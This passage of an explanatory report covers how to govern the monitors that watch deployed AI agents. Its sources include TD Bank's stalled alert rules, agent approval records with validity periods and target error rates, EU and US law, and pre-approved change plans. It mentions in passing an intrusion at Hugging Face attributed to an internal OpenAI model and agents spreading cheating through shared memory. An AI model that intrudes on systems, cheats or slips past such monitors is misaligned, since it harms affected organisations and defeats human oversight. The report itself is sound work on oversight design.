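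The backlog also helps explain why the rules didn't change. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. The bank could therefore remove countries from the list but not add any. In August 2020 it dropped a plan to include Zelle in some existing rules on terrorist financing because doing so would have produced too many alerts. In effect, a nearly fixed limit on the number of alerts determined which risks the bank would look for while its business grew.

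Software projects added to the delay. The bank paused all changes to its rules during an upgrade that began in late 2016 and was due to finish in October 2017, but took until December 2019. It then paused changes again while it moved to another system, and added no new rules for four years, according to FinCEN. The two official accounts differ slightly. FinCEN says the bank added a dozen rules between 2013 and 2015, while the Justice Department dates the standstill from at least 2014. FinCEN also mentions a new Zelle rule in February 2023. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

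The bank's periodic reviews of its coverage did not prevent any of this. Several wrongly reported that the system covered a common type of electronic payment, because nobody had tested which transactions it examined. The compliance officer left a subordinate to approve rule changes and had no direct authority over the head of the monitoring technology. A company that copies this arrangement for its AI agents could have a named owner and an annual review and still not know what its monitor covers.

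### What an approval should contain

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard record for each AI agent system that a financial firm uses. It states what the system may do, under which controls and on what evidence. It also names an accountable owner, sets a period of validity and lists the changes that would void it. These normally include:

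- use for a new kind of work;
- a new type of action with more serious consequences;
- the removal of a critical control;
- new access, or a new owner;
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other;
- a change of model or harness that could alter the behaviour tested.

The proposal is a working draft without results from a trial. It records minimum conditions that the system must pass, but has no separate entry for a monitor's target error rates. A threshold approval needs those too, since without them nobody can tell later whether the threshold still does what the company approved. For the customer-service company's threshold of 85, the record might look like this:

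| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager who can pause the agents |
| Population | 1,000 agents, with their model version, harness, tasks and tools |
| Target false positive rate | 0.1% |
| Minimum detection | 35 of 50 planted harmful cases |
| Valid until | Three months from approval, or the first voiding change |
| Voiding changes | A new tool, a new kind of customer, a shared memory, or a model version that fails the short check |
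| If the approval lapses | Agents need human approval for refunds above $50 |

The last entry gives the company some reason not to let an approval expire. If agents kept all their permissions afterwards, the company would lose little by letting it lapse. Hsu and colleagues similarly classify a system without a valid definition of its limits and controls as "unprofiled", and require the firm to correct the problem, suspend the agents' work or formally accept a high risk.

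The period of validity limits how long an unannounced change can go unnoticed. If such a change happens on a random day and the company checks every 90 days, it will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. If it raises the miss rate from 20% to 34% and there are 100 harmful runs a day, the monitor would miss an average of about 630 additional harmful runs before the check, or 315 if the company checked every 45 days. Hsu and colleagues also suggest revoking approvals automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews them with fresh information. That prevents forgotten approvals from staying in force, but renewal would become a formality if it took only a signature. TD Bank's inaccurate reviews suggest that the owner should have to submit new test results.

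A record for each agent would still miss faults in the platform on which a company builds its agents. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees build agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that a fault in a shared component would appear in every agent at once but in none of their records. They therefore propose a separate record for the platform. If that record became void, so would the records of all agents that depend on the platform. This is logical, but it gives the team releasing an update a reason not to call it significant, since doing so could invalidate thousands of approvals. It would be safer to decide in advance which platform changes count as significant than to let that team decide.

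### What the law requires

The United States has little general law on this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards institute, but it imposes no duties. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. The document leaves open how often to monitor. A company therefore can't cite it as the source of a validity period or a target error rate.

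Banks have detailed rules for managing the risks of their statistical models, but Hsu and colleagues note that the guidance US banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI. Banks must still detect money laundering, whatever software they use.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring regular review. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The system also needs a new check against the Act's requirements, called a conformity assessment, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Neither rule sets an alarm threshold or a schedule for reviewing one, though a monitoring plan could reasonably include both.

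The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system before treating the duties as binding. The duties probably would not apply to agents that only handle ordinary refunds, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

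Separate duties already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that the Act requires them to have a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the EU's and California's rules, applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a framework that covered only released products would not have applied to it.

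### Pre-approved changes

Repeated approval could make agents worse by delaying useful updates, including safety fixes. A company that updates its model weekly and takes three weeks to recalibrate each time would need 156 weeks of recalibration for a year's updates. It would have to slow its updates, run several recalibrations at once or ignore its own rule. A rule that people routinely ignore offers little protection, so this objection applies even to a company that cares mainly about safety.

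The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the same problem in medical AI by approving a predetermined change control plan together with a device, which a December 2022 change in the law allows. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, what results count as a pass, and what the risks are. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn, if the provider planned and documented the changes in the first assessment.

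The customer-service company could pre-approve new model versions as long as the tasks, tools and ways of communicating stay the same. Each version would have to pass a short check in which the monitor raises no more than 20 false alarms in 10,000 acceptable test runs and flags at least 35 of 50 planted cases of misbehaviour. If the planted cases are independent, a version will pass that part of the check about 97% of the time when the monitor still detects 80% of such misbehaviour, but only about 10% of the time when detection has fallen to 60%. With 52 updates a year, the planted cases would trigger one or two unnecessary recalibrations. These would take about five weeks of work, compared with 156 if every update required recalibration.

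This answers most of the objection for routine updates, but a plan can only cover changes that somebody foresaw. A new shared notebook should void the approval, because it could let cheating spread. As with any recalibration, the pass marks have to stay fixed.

Another difference from medicine is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, while a company with AI agents would usually approve its own. TD Bank in effect had an internal rule that changes must not produce more alerts. To avoid a similar rule, a company with AI agents could have someone outside the product team approve the plan and look for any pass mark that makes it easier to reduce alarms than to increase them.

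### When no single organisation controls the agents

A company can assign an owner and a validity period to a threshold only for agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of common governance. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can act on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues argue that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

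Setting a population threshold requires a record of what the agents normally do, agreement on which behaviour is acceptable, and the power to respond to an alarm. In a shared marketplace, each company may have only its own part of the record. Suppose ten companies each see a weekly score rise by one standard deviation, which is too little to raise an alarm at a threshold of three. If the scores are independent, their average would have risen by 3.2 of its own standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm, but nobody can calculate that average unless the companies share their data. Privacy law, contracts and competition may prevent them from doing so.

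Even with shared data, the companies may want different thresholds. Under the cost rule, if a needless pause costs a seller $5,000 and a missed incident causes $20,000 of harm, the seller's agent should pause when the probability of harm exceeds 20%. But if the seller bears only $1,000 of that harm and others bear the rest, the best threshold for the seller rises to 83%. A marketplace operator could require a common threshold for entry, but it would need the sellers' agreement or enough power to exclude those that refuse.

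In an open environment, there may be nobody who can impose controls. A monitor can't calculate what share of agents are misbehaving if nobody knows how many there are, and it can't build a history for an agent that keeps changing its identity. Even a public body that measured a worrying trend might have no means to pause the agents behind it. Reid and colleagues conclude that control has to shift towards shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, and they list standards for agent identity among the things still missing. They identify gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but make no policy recommendations.

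The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to piece together evidence held by separate organisations, even when they cooperate. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare the stolen credentials each had found until 20 July, when they realised they were probably investigating the same event. Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body for reporting serious AI flaws and no infrastructure for acting on them collectively. Companies whose agents interact could at least agree in advance whom to call when an alarm may involve someone else's agents, which is much easier than agreeing on a common threshold.
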